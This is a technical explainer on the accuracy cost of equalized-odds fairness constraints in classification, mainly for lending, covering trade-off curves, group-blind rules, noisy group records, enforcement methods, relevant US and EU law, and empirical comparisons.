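| Accuracy cost (points) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.22 |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.20 to 0.15 lowers accuracy by 0.10 points, but tightening it from 0.05 to 0 lowers it by 0.51. A lender that accepts a gap of 0.10 avoids almost three quarters of the accuracy loss from exact equality. Later reductions lower accuracy more because the lender reverses its closest calls first, then has to reverse decisions it was more confident about.

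In general, each further tightening of the fairness constraint by the same amount raises the minimum error rate by at least as much as the last, so the trade-off curve is convex. Zeng and colleagues prove this for a single linear constraint, such as equal opportunity. It also holds for equalized odds, because the gaps in true and false positive rates and the error rate are all linear in the probabilities of approval.

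The trade-off curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. If f is the best classifier at tolerance δ₁ and g is the best at δ₂, the lender can toss a fair coin for each applicant and follow f on heads and g on tails. The error rate and every group's TPR and FPR are then the averages of their values under f and g, so neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap is larger than the average of δ₁ and δ₂. The best classifier at that average tolerance has an error rate no higher than this mixture's. A biased coin extends the argument to the other points on the line.

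The argument works for any number of groups, but only if classifiers can be randomised and the tolerance is defined as a difference. Menon and Williamson warn that their convexity result doesn't cover a measure based on the ratio of two rates. A convex cost curve can also have straight segments, as in the predictability example, where the cost falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero.

Wang and colleagues reach a compatible result by writing the best attainable accuracy as a convex optimisation problem. With two groups and two labels, the problem has eight variables, one for the rate of each prediction in each combination of group and label. One constraint requires that some classifier using the available features can produce these rates. When they left out this constraint, the estimated best accuracy was close to 100% at every fairness tolerance, so the fairness limits alone give almost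 no information about the accuracy cost.

A lender that knows each person's η and group can estimate the curve without the underlying features. Sharma and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper on soft labels (values or estimates of η), but only for demographic parity and equal opportunity.

### Theoretical bounds

Computing the exact cost requires each group's full ROC curve. A bound needs less information but may be far from the true value. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper limit on accuracy from the total variation distance between a group's positives and negatives. This distance, V, is the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any classifier can achieve in the group. If q is the share of the less common label in the whole population, no classifier that meets the tolerance δ can have an accuracy above

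(1 − q) + q × V + (share of the population in the other group) × δ.

The formula applies to each group in turn, and the lower result is the limit.

For the predictability example, the bound is exact. Group 0 has V = 0.383, so the error rate must be at least 30.9% − δ/2, which the fair optimum achieves until the constraint stops binding. The bound is much weaker for the base-rate example. Both groups have V = 0.683, so at δ = 0 the error rate must be at least 11.1%. The fair optimum's error rate is 14.8%, but the bound doesn't show that fairness reduces accuracy, because it is below even the unconstrained optimum's error rate of 13.5%.

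Zhong and Tandon also estimate their upper limits on accuracy for real datasets, with race as the group. Requiring exact equalized odds lowers the limit from 80.1% to 69.5% for COMPAS, from 81.4% to 72.4% for a law school dataset, and from 91.4% to 89.0% for Adult. A difference between two upper limits is not itself an accuracy cost, and at least one of the three distances they estimate for COMPAS must be wrong. They estimate the distance between positives and negatives at 0.55 overall, but at only 0.31 and 0.34 within the two groups. Pooling the groups can increase the distance by no more than the difference in racial mix between positives and negatives, which is about 0.08 in ProPublica's file.

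Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a bound that needs no information about the features. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly and the base rates differ, its error rate is at least

q × (1 − gap in approval rates / gap in base rates).

The proof uses the fact that, under equalized odds, the absolute gap in approval rates equals the absolute gap in base rates times |TPR − FPR|. It also uses the fact that the error rate is a weighted sum of 1 − TPR and FPR, where both weights are at least q.

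The bound implies that if a classifier is accurate and has equal error rates across groups, its approval rates must differ by nearly as much as the groups' base rates. In the original base-rate example, the fair optimum's approval rates differ by 19.8 points, which gives a minimum error rate of 11.9%. Its actual error rate is 14.8%. If the lender also had to keep the approval rates within 5 points of each other, its error rate would be at least 29.2%, not far below the 35% from refusing everyone.

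## What changes when the classifier may not use group membership?

The fair optimum described so far requires each applicant's group and often applies a different cutoff to each group. US law forbids group-specific cutoffs for employment tests and restricts them in lending. A group-blind classifier makes decisions without the applicant's group as an input, although the lender can still use group records to build it. The best blind classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a threshold that varies from person to person. It is sometimes as accurate as the group-aware fair optimum and sometimes much less accurate.

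### A threshold for each person

A blind lender can't use an applicant's chance of repaying given their group. Instead, it has four quantities that depend only on the features x:

- r = P(Y = 1 | x), the chance that an applicant with these features repays;
- g = P(A = 1 | x), the chance that the applicant belongs to group 1;
- η₁ and η₀, the chances of repaying if the applicant belongs to group 1 or group 0.

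They are related by r = gη₁ + (1 − g)η₀. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate blind rule approves when r exceeds 1/2.

Approving an applicant still moves the two gaps between the groups, but the lender can only calculate the expected effect. In proportion to the applicant's share of the population, an approval changes the TPR gap by w₁ and the FPR gap by w₂, where

w₁ = gη₁ / p₁₁ − (1 − g)η₀ / p₀₁ and

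w₂ = g(1 − η₁) / p₁₀ − (1 − g)(1 − η₀) / p₀₀.

As before, pₐᵧ is the share of all applicants who are in group a and have label y. The weight w₁ is positive when the applicant's features are more common among group 1's repayers than among group 0's. The weight w₂ makes the same comparison for defaulters.

Zeng and colleagues derive these weights and the optimal blind rule for a single constraint. The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma extends the rule to both constraints, with one multiplier for each gap. The lender approves when

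r > 1/2 + (t₁w₁ + t₂w₂) / 2.

In the group-aware rule, the corresponding weights depend only on η within each group, so the inequality reduces to one threshold per group. In the group-blind rule, g, η₁ and η₀ can all vary separately, so two applicants with the same chance of repaying can face different thresholds. With discrete features, the lender may again have to randomise decisions at the threshold.

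### An example with two districts

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for loans, and 500 in group 1 and 100 in group 0 would repay. A test passes 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The lender also knows each applicant's district. In group 1, 80% live in the north, and in group 0, 80% live in the south. Within each group, district is unrelated to repayment or the test result.

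| District and test result | Group 1: repaid / defaulted | Group 0: repaid / defaulted | Chance of repaying (r) | Chance of group 1 (g) | Fair threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, pass | 320 / 80 | 16 / 36 | 74% | 88% | 55% |
| South, pass | 80 / 20 | 64 / 144 | 47% | 32% | 42% |
| North, fail | 80 / 320 | 4 / 144 | 15% | 73% | 51% |
| South, fail | 20 / 80 | 16 / 576 | 5% | 14% | 49% |

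Without a constraint, the blind lender approves only northerners who pass. Its error rate is 19%, but its TPR is 64% in group 1 and 16% in group 0, and its FPR is 16% in group 1 and 4% in group 0.

The last column shows the thresholds for t₁ = 0.05 and t₂ = 0. The threshold for southerners who pass falls below their 47% chance of repaying, so they now get loans, and no other decision changes. Everyone who passes the test is approved, which gives both groups a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. The multipliers aren't unique, since with t₂ at zero, any t₁ from about 0.021 to 0.229 leads to the same decisions.

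The constraint makes the blind lender approve 308 people it would otherwise reject, 100 of them from group 1. Those 100 are approved because they live where most of group 0 lives. Of them, 80 repay, but the lender can't distinguish the group 1 applicants from the 208 members of group 0 with the same features, of whom only 64 repay. The newly approved applicants include 144 repayers and 164 defaulters, so the lender makes 20 more errors and its error rate rises to 20%.

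Without the constraint, a group-aware lender would minimize its error rate, at 15%, by approving everyone in group 1 who passes and refusing everyone in group 0. Under equalized odds, it would also approve the 260 members of group 0 who pass, and no other decisions would change. The two lenders end up with the same fair classifier, but they start from different ones, so the constraint changes decisions about different people.

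### When the ordinary blind classifier already complies

If the features depend on the group only through the label, repayers have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do defaulters. Both weights are then zero for every applicant. Every blind classifier satisfies equalized odds, so the lender can use the most accurate one.

The base-rate example works this way, so the most accurate blind rule is also the group-aware fair optimum, a common cutoff of 0.310. The feature x is still correlated with group membership. An applicant with x = 2 has a 70% chance of belonging to group 1, compared with 39% at x = −2, because group 1 has more repayers. This correlation doesn't create unequal error rates, because x provides no further information about the group once we know whether the applicant repays.

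### Why dropping the attribute can fail

In the district example, the test meets this condition but the district doesn't. Whether a blind lender uses the district depends on how strongly the district indicates group membership. In the next table, the share of each group that lives in its own main district varies, but it is always equal across groups.

| Share living in their group's main district | Whom the unconstrained blind lender approves | TPR gap (points) | FPR gap (points) | Error rate |
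|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to just under 75% | everyone who passes | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 80% | northerners who pass | 48 | 12 | 19% |
| 90% | northerners who pass | 64 | 16 | 17% |
| 100% | northerners who pass | 80 | 20 | 15% |

Below 75%, the district predicts the group too weakly to change any decision. Above 75%, the lender becomes more accurate by refusing southerners who pass, which creates gaps between the groups. At 100%, the district identifies the group perfectly, so removing the group from the data changes nothing.

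Deleting the district would restore equalized odds here, at the same accuracy as the fair optimum. Deleting one feature rarely works this well on real data, because information about group membership may be spread over dozens of features, and a feature that indicates the group may also contain legitimate information about repayment. Deleting every feature that indicates the group can even make equalized odds harder to satisfy, as the predictability example shows.

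### How much accuracy blindness costs

A blind fair classifier can't be more accurate than the best group-aware fair classifier, because a lender that knows the group can ignore it. The table gives the error rates of the best classifiers of each kind.

| Example | Aware, unconstrained | Blind, unconstrained | Aware, fair | Blind, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates of 50% and 20% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
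| Two districts | 15.0% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Unequal predictability, x only | 23.4% | 23.4% | 30.9% | 42.4% |
| Unequal predictability, x and district | 23.4% | 23.4% | 30.9% | 32.6% |

In the first two examples, barring the classifier from using group membership does not increase the error rate once equalized odds is required. In the predictability example, where both base rates are 50% but x is less informative about group 0, it increases the error rate by 11.5 percentage points.

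The group-aware optimum singles out group 1 for worse decisions. A blind lender can't do that, but it knows that applicants with an extreme x are more likely to belong to group 1 (63% of those with x = 2 do). The blind fair optimum therefore approves applicants whose x is between 0 and 1.61, or below −1.61. It refuses the applicants most likely to repay and lends to those most likely to default, which gives both groups a TPR of 57.6% and an FPR of 42.4%. If approval must never become less likely as x rises, a blind classifier can satisfy equalized odds only by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, which results in an error rate of 50%.

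Allowing a tolerance of δ = 0.05 helps, but the best blind classifier still has an error rate of 34.7%, compared with 28.4% for the best aware one.

The last row of the table adds a district that again contains 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and is otherwise unrelated to repayment. The blind lender can now keep its decisions about southerners unchanged and lose accuracy only in the north, where most of group 1 lives. The error rate falls to 32.6%. This optimum still refuses the strongest northern applicants. The lender could avoid that by replacing 64% of its northern decisions with fair coin tosses, which would raise the error rate to 33.3%. The district is a proxy for the group, and here it makes the fair classifier more accurate, although it made the unconstrained classifier less fair in the earlier example. Members of group 0 who live in the north also get less accurate decisions,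 because the lender treats them like their neighbours.

These comparisons assume that the lender knows all the probabilities. In practice, a blind rule requires estimates of how likely each applicant is to belong to each combination of group and label. Yang and colleagues compared blind and aware versions of several fairness methods on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the performance gap between the blind and aware versions was larger on COMPAS, which they attribute to the dataset's smaller size. They did not report this comparison for equalized odds.

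### Noisy group records

Both kinds of optimal fair classifier depend on group records, which may be wrong or missing. US credit rules, for example, generally forbid lenders from asking about race or sex, except for most home loans, so analysts often infer race from surnames and addresses.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when the records used to build the classifier contain errors but the true group is available at decision time. They applied the method of Hardt and colleagues that adjusts yes/no predictions with four probabilities. They proved that neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap can become larger than in the original classifier if two conditions hold:

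- among people with the same true group and label, errors in the group record are independent of the original prediction;
- for each label, the shares of wrong records in the two groups add up to no more than 1, and each share is below 1.

The second condition is easy to meet. If each record is wrong with the same probability, any error rate up to 50% is allowed. The first is harder to meet. It might hold if a lender guesses race from surnames and predicts repayment from income, but it fails if the lender tends to get both wrong for the same people. Awasthi and colleagues also constructed counterexamples in which a moderate violation of the first condition, or a minimal violation of the second, widens a gap.

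Noise in the group records makes the groups look more alike than they are, so the method corrects too little. Suppose that 20% of the group records in the predictability example are wrong at random. The lender sees TPRs of 81.1% and 72.1% instead of 84.1% and 69.1%, and reverses 14% of its decisions about group 1 instead of 22%. The true gaps shrink from 15 points to 5.1, and the error rate is 28.3%, compared with 30.9% under exact equality. The noise has the same effect as a tolerance of 0.051. Awasthi and colleagues proved that noise cannot raise the error rate above that of exact correction in balanced cases like this one, where all four combinations of group and label are equally common. They found some exceptions in unbalanced simulations, mostly small.

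They also tested the method on 1,885 survey records about drug use, with gender as the group. A classifier predicted each person's gender from two personality traits and was wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamine use, the correction based on predicted gender reduced the TPR gap from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points and the FPR gap from 10.6 to 6.5. The error rate rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, compared with 35.2% when the correction used the true gender. For cannabis use, the FPR gap grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this increase to the limited sample, since the gap also grew when the correction used the true gender.

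The results were worse when group records were deliberately corrupted only for people the original classifier had misclassified, which violates the first condition. On the Adult dataset, even moderate corruption of this kind made the gaps much larger than in the original classifier.

### Several sensitive attributes

With more than one sensitive attribute, the lender must choose which groups to compare. It can equalise error rates by race and by sex separately, which Yang and colleagues call independent fairness, or across every combination of the two, which they call intersectional fairness. Separate comparisons can miss large differences between the combined groups. Suppose the TPR is 90% for white men and black women but 70% for white women and black men, with equally many repayers in each of the four groups. The TPR is then 80% for each race and each sex. Equalising the TPR across all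 four groups would also equalise it by race and by sex, because the TPR for each race or sex is an average over its subgroups.

For intersectional fairness, Yang and colleagues treat each combination as one value of a single attribute, S. The blind fair optimum then approves an applicant when r exceeds

c + Σ k(m, y) × P(Y = y, S = m | x) / P(Y = y, S = m),

where the sum covers every combination m and both labels. Here c is the threshold set by the costs of the two errors (1/2 if they are equal), and the constants k(m, y) come from the multipliers. For each label, the constants add up to zero across the combinations, so raising the threshold for applicants who resemble one group's repayers means lowering it for those who resemble another's. With two groups, the formula reduces to the one with t₁ and t₂.

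The equalized odds version in Yang and colleagues' extended paper divides the terms for defaulters by P(Y = 0, S = m) a second time. This doesn't follow from their general theorem and appears to be a slip.

Two sexes and four racial categories make eight groups, so the lender has to estimate sixteen probabilities for each applicant. Some combinations may be rare, which would make the estimates unreliable. Comparing groups separately by race and by sex requires fewer constraints, and Yang and colleagues derive a similar threshold for this case.

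### What the law allows

The clearest US ban on group-specific cutoffs applies to employment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for", or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The ban's effect on a fair optimum depends on the case. If x in the base-rate example were a hiring test, an employer could satisfy equalized odds by using the same cutoff, 0.310, for everyone. But the same decisions could also be described as using different thresholds for the two groups, 0.65 and 0.317, on the predicted chance of success, which sounds much more like what the Act prohibits. In the predictability example, the group-aware optimum randomly reverses some test-based decisions for one group only, and the ban on altering results appears to rule that out.

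The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, colour, sex, age and national origin (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). A lower threshold for one race would be hard to reconcile with the Act. One exception was the special purpose credit programme, which let lenders direct credit to a disadvantaged group. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for such a programme. According to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026), this part of the rule covers for-profit lenders.

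The same rule removed the main federal reason for lenders to compare outcomes between groups. Under disparate-impact liability, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its neutral policy harmed one group and had no legitimate business justification. The credit regulation had included this "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, now states that the Act does not recognise such liability. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and the rule took effect on July 21.

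The credit rule is part of a wider change in policy. Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and the 1991 Act wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law, so workers can still sue. The credit rule also leaves the Fair Housing Act and state law in place, and California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the credit rule in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration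 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs).

A blind classifier may not remove the legal risk. Its fair thresholds depend on g, the chance that an applicant belongs to group 1. Financial Services Perspectives notes that using neutral criteria as proxies for a protected group still counts as intentional discrimination under the new credit rule. A court could plausibly apply this rule to thresholds a lender calculated from g in order to change one group's approval rate.

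European law addresses an earlier step, the use of group data to build and test a system. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article doesn't settle whether the finished system may apply different thresholds to different groups, which is a question for equality law.

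## How is the constraint enforced, and what has it cost on real data?

A lender never knows the true probabilities of repayment. It has only past records and a model trained on them. It can enforce equalized odds by adjusting the model's output, changing how it trains the model, or changing the records. On real data, the cost has ranged from almost nothing to a fifth of a lender's profit.

### Adjusting a trained score

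The lender trains a model without any constraint, then scores a second set of past applicants who were not in the training data. From their scores and outcomes, it draws an ROC curve for each group and chooses the groups' error rates. Under exact equality, it needs only the best point in the overlap of the groups' areas. With a tolerance, each group can have its own point. Cruz and Hardt (2023) show in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* how to find all the points at once with a linear programme. In the notation used here, it minimises the sum over the groups of

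pₐ₀ × FPRₐ + pₐ₁ × (1 − TPRₐ),

where pₐᵧ is again the share of all applicants who are in group a and have label y. Each group's point must lie within the convex hull of its ROC curve, and no two groups' TPRs or FPRs may differ by more than δ.

The lender then turns the points into decision rules, using fixed thresholds where they are enough and randomised decisions elsewhere. Allowing some difference in error rates between groups can make the randomisation unnecessary. In a four-group example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality requires random decisions, but a tolerance of 0.05 lets every group stay on its own hull.

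Adjustment works with any model that produces a score. If the tolerance changes, the lender solves the programme again without changing the model, which usually takes a few seconds. The calculation uses only counts by group, label and score, so Hardt and colleagues suggest that a lender could do it without exposing individual records. The main drawback is that the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjustment only when the lender can't get better features or more data.

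### Training with the constraint

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed a widely used alternative in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). It reduces the fair problem to a series of ordinary training runs in which some records count more than others. The weights depend on the multipliers t₁ and t₂, the prices on the TPR gap and the FPR gap. A mistake about a repayer in group a counts

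1 − s·t₁ / pₐ₁,

and a mistake about a defaulter counts

1 + s·t₂ / pₐ₀,

where s is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier with every weight equal to 1, and measure the two gaps.
2. If group 1 has the higher TPR, raise t₁, which lowers the weight of its repayers and raises the weight of group 0's. If group 1 has the higher FPR, raise t₂. If group 0 has the higher rate, lower the multiplier instead.
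3. Retrain with the new weights, measure the gaps again, and repeat.
4. For each new applicant, pick one of the trained classifiers at random and follow its prediction.

The method uses the group only to set the weights, so it can also train a group-blind classifier. In the district example, the unconstrained blind lender refused southerners who passed the test because 144 of them repaid and 164 defaulted. With t₁ = 0.05 and t₂ = 0, each repayer in group 1 has weight 0.8 and each repayer in group 0 has weight 2. The repayers among the southerners who passed now have a total weight of 192, which exceeds the 164 defaulters, so ordinary training on the weighted records approves these southerners and produces the fair optimum.

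Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the method to problems with more than two labels in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. They treat the problem as a game in which one player picks the classifier and the other picks the multipliers, and they bound how far the average of all rounds is from an equilibrium. The bound has one term for imperfect training and another that is proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the second term.

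Random choice among the classifiers matters most when no fixed set of weights gives a fair result. In the predictability example, the right multipliers reduce all of group 1's weights to zero. The algorithm keeps overshooting this point, so it produces a sensible classifier for group 1 in some rounds and a perverse one in others. Their average has the required error rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a lender that wants a deterministic classifier could fix the multipliers at their average and train once more. They warn that this may reduce accuracy or violate the constraint slightly. In the predictability example, the violation would be large, with the gap returning to 15 points or more.

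Penalty methods train only once. They minimise

prediction loss + λ × measure of unfairness,

where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The measured gaps are a poor choice for the second term because they change in jumps, as individual decisions flip, and most training algorithms need a smooth function. Penalty methods therefore use a smooth substitute, such as a statistical measure of how strongly the prediction depends on the group among people with the same label. The substitute can be small while the true gap is not. The lender also doesn't know in advance which λ will produce which gap, so it may have to train many models.

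Woodworth and colleagues give a theoretical reason for accepting a substitute. They prove that no efficient algorithm can always find an approximately fair classifier that does nearly as well as the best fair linear one. The proof assumes that a problem about random logical formulas is hard, which is unproved. They construct a population in which one group has only two possible feature values, which predict its labels fairly well. Matching that group's error rates then requires accurate predictions for the other group, whose labels are as hard to predict as those in any known hard problem.

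Their substitute is a condition on covariances. A score R has "equalized correlations" if

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A).

For a linear score, this condition is a single linear equation in the model's coefficients, so training remains easy. It is equivalent to equalized odds for linear scores if the features, group and label are jointly normal, but a binary label cannot be normally distributed. In general, the condition is weaker than equalized odds, and thresholding a score that meets it can still produce unequal error rates.

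### Resampling the data

The lender can also apply weights by changing the training data. It draws records at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and then trains an ordinary model on the new sample. A common scheme chooses the weights so that group and label become independent:

weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / pₐᵧ.

In the base-rate example, where 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 repay, the weights are 0.7 for group 1's repayers, 1.3 for its defaulters, 1.75 for group 0's repayers and 0.81 for its defaulters. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 35%, so knowing the group no longer helps predict repayment once x is known. The most accurate classifier on the weighted sample uses the cutoff of 0.310 for both groups, which is the fair optimum.

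This scheme removes only differences in base rates. In the predictability example, the base rates are already equal, so every weight is 1 and resampling leaves both gaps at 15 points. Resampling also adds no information about a small group. If the lender has 50 repayers from that group and draws each ten times, the model still learns from only 50 people.

Other methods change the features instead of the mix of records. Cruz and Hardt tested two of these. One learns a new representation of each person that hides the group, and the other removes the linear correlation between the features and the group. Both performed poorly. The first could get close to equal error rates, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

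### When adjustment loses accuracy

Whether adjustment can reach the fair optimum depends on what is adjusted. Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting η can reach it, because the fair optimum needs only η and the group. But Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which adjusting the most accurate classifier leaves it no better than a coin toss.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 0 repay. The lender has a pass/fail test that is right for 90% of repayers and 90% of defaulters in both groups. The most accurate classifier ignores the test, because group membership is a better predictor. It approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error rate of 5%. Its yes/no answers contain no information about who within a group will repay. To satisfy equalized odds, a lender that can adjust only these answers must give everyone the same chance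 of a loan, so half of its decisions will be wrong.

The probabilities behind those answers do contain this information:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying, test passed | 99.4% | 32.1% |
| Chance of repaying, test failed | 67.9% | 0.6% |

With a threshold of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0, the lender approves exactly the people who passed. Both groups then have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, so the error rate is 10%. Equalized odds therefore raises the error rate by 5 percentage points if the lender adjusts the probabilities, but by 45 points if it adjusts the yes/no answers.

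Tang and Zhang attribute the loss to an extra constraint. Adjusting yes/no answers is equivalent to training under equalized odds while also requiring that, among members of a group who received the same original answer, repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval. In this example, everyone in group 1 received the same answer, so this requirement applies to the whole group.

A poor score causes the same problem. In a second example from Woodworth and colleagues, the model may use only one feature. Training without a constraint selects group membership, so everyone in a group gets the same score, and no adjustment can improve it. Adding the constraint during training leads to the test being selected instead. With the numbers above, the constrained model has a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the adjusted model.

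Some later papers overstate this result. For example, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) cite it in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* as showing that adjustment can't achieve the best accuracy under equalized odds. That is true when adjusting yes/no answers or poor scores, but not when adjusting η. Whether a real lender can get near the best accuracy by adjustment therefore depends on how close its score is to η.

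### Sampling error in small groups

Every method relies on estimated error rates, and the estimates are least reliable for small groups. Suppose a lender has records on 10,000 applicants, of whom 5% belong to group 0, and 20% of that group repaid. The estimate of group 0's TPR then depends on only 100 people. If the true TPR is 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points. If group 1 has the same TPR and half of its 9,500 applicants repaid, its margin is about 1.2 points. The lender can't verify a tolerance of 0.05 with these records. To reduce group 0's margin to 2 points, it would need about 1,800 repayers from that group, or 180,000 applicants in total.

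Woodworth and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any classifier chosen independently of the sample. With probability at least 1 − ε, the larger of the two gaps in the sample differs from the true one by at most

2 × √(ln(16/ε) / m),

where m is the expected number of people in the rarest combination of group and label. For m = 100 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 48 points. This is much wider than the ordinary margin of error because it covers every possible set of rates.

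Training with the constraint makes the problem worse, because the algorithm selects a classifier that appears fair on the sample. A classifier with a true TPR of 75% in group 1 and 65% in group 0 has about a 4% chance of showing a gap of less than 2 points on the records above. An algorithm that searches hundreds of such classifiers could easily find several that pass by luck. Woodworth and colleagues show that the true gap of the selected classifier can grow with the complexity of the set it comes from. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) notes that the guarantee for the reductions approach weakens in the same way.

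They solve this by splitting the data. The lender trains a classifier with an approximate constraint on one half, then adjusts its yes/no answers on the other half. For two groups, the second step chooses only four probabilities, so it can overfit only slightly, and the guarantee on the final gap doesn't depend on the classifier's complexity. The adjustment also adds little error if the first step has nearly equalised the rates. They prove that closing a gap of α raises the error rate by at most α.

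This two-step method is statistically close to the best possible, but no efficient algorithm exists in general for the first step. Zhang and colleagues tried a practical version on two datasets, training with the constraint until the gap fell below a set level and then adjusting the output. The results were usually between those of the two methods used separately.

### Credit, detention and public policy

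In a case study, Hardt and colleagues compared the profit a lender could make under several fairness criteria, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race recorded as Asian, white, Hispanic or black. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that lending is profitable when the chance of non-default is above 82%, which makes a loan to a defaulter 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as refusing a non-defaulter. For each criterion, they found the most profitable thresholds that satisfied it and compared the profit with the maximum possible with no fairness constraint.

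| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each race, no constraint | 100% |
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The lender loses almost three times as much profit under equalized odds as under equal opportunity. The score predicts default more accurately for white borrowers than for the other groups, and the lender can use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity but not under equalized odds. The lender is also more cautious under equalized odds, so non-defaulters of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

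Equalized odds reduces the lender's profit by 19.8%, while knowing a borrower's race raises it by only 0.7%. As in the predictability example, the loss comes mainly from unequal accuracy across groups rather than from the use of race.

These percentages measure lost profit, not lost accuracy. Profit is what remains after losses, so a modest change in decisions can remove a large share of it. The percentages also depend on how default is defined. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because the higher default rate makes the criteria easier to tell apart. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, the chance of such a default is 18%, while the chance of default on a particular new loan is about 2%.

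Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues measured a different kind of loss in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Using ProPublica's records from Broward County, they looked for rules that detain 30% of defendants and prevent as much violent crime as possible. They compared the best unconstrained rule with the best rules under demographic parity, under a version of demographic parity that allows for legitimate risk factors, and under equal FPRs. Each constraint led to more violent crime by released defendants, and each constrained rule detained some low-risk defendants whom the unconstrained rule would release. They did not test equalized odds, but because it requires equal TPRs as well as equal FPRs, the best rule under it could not have prevented more violent crime than the best rule under equal FPRs alone.

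Rodolfa and colleagues were more optimistic in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020). They studied several public policy problems and disputed the common belief that fairness must reduce accuracy there. But they equalised only the TPR, which can reduce accuracy far less than equalized odds does, so their finding doesn't show that equalized odds would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

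### Twenty methods against simple adjustment

Cruz and Hardt ran the largest comparison of enforcement methods, and they tested equalized odds itself. They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a government survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health coverage, employment, and whether a person had moved house. The groups were white, black, Asian and other. They combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, which gave 20 algorithms including the models without any fairness method. They trained each algorithm 50 times per task with different settings. In total they trained 11,000 models, including those for a repeat with only two groups and for a smaller medical survey.

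Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. The comparisons often set an adjusted model that met the constraint exactly against trained models that met it only roughly. They also used different underlying models, so a fairness method could appear more accurate just because its score was better. To fix the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt adjusted to every tolerance in steps of 0.01. To fix the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes the score from a fairness-trained model, chooses the most accurate threshold for each group with no constraint, and records the accuracy. This measures the quality of the score separately from the fairness of the decisions.

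On each task, Cruz and Hardt selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds. At every tolerance, this single adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the 95% confidence interval. The selected model always used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. On three of the five tasks, its score came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such methods can produce good scores. But once they had chosen the score, Cruz and Hardt only had to change the thresholds to meet each tolerance.

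Adjustment also took less training time. The reductions approach took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting on the income and health coverage tasks. A simpler version that tries a grid of multipliers was also slow.

The gap depended heavily on which groups Cruz and Hardt compared. For income, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups but only 0.16 when the data contained only white and black people. With these two groups, the gap was below 0.01 for employment and for moving house. The bound from Woodworth and colleagues implies that exact equalized odds would reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point on those two tasks. Cruz and Hardt advise against using those tasks to compare fairness methods for two groups, since even an unconstrained model almost satisfies the criterion.

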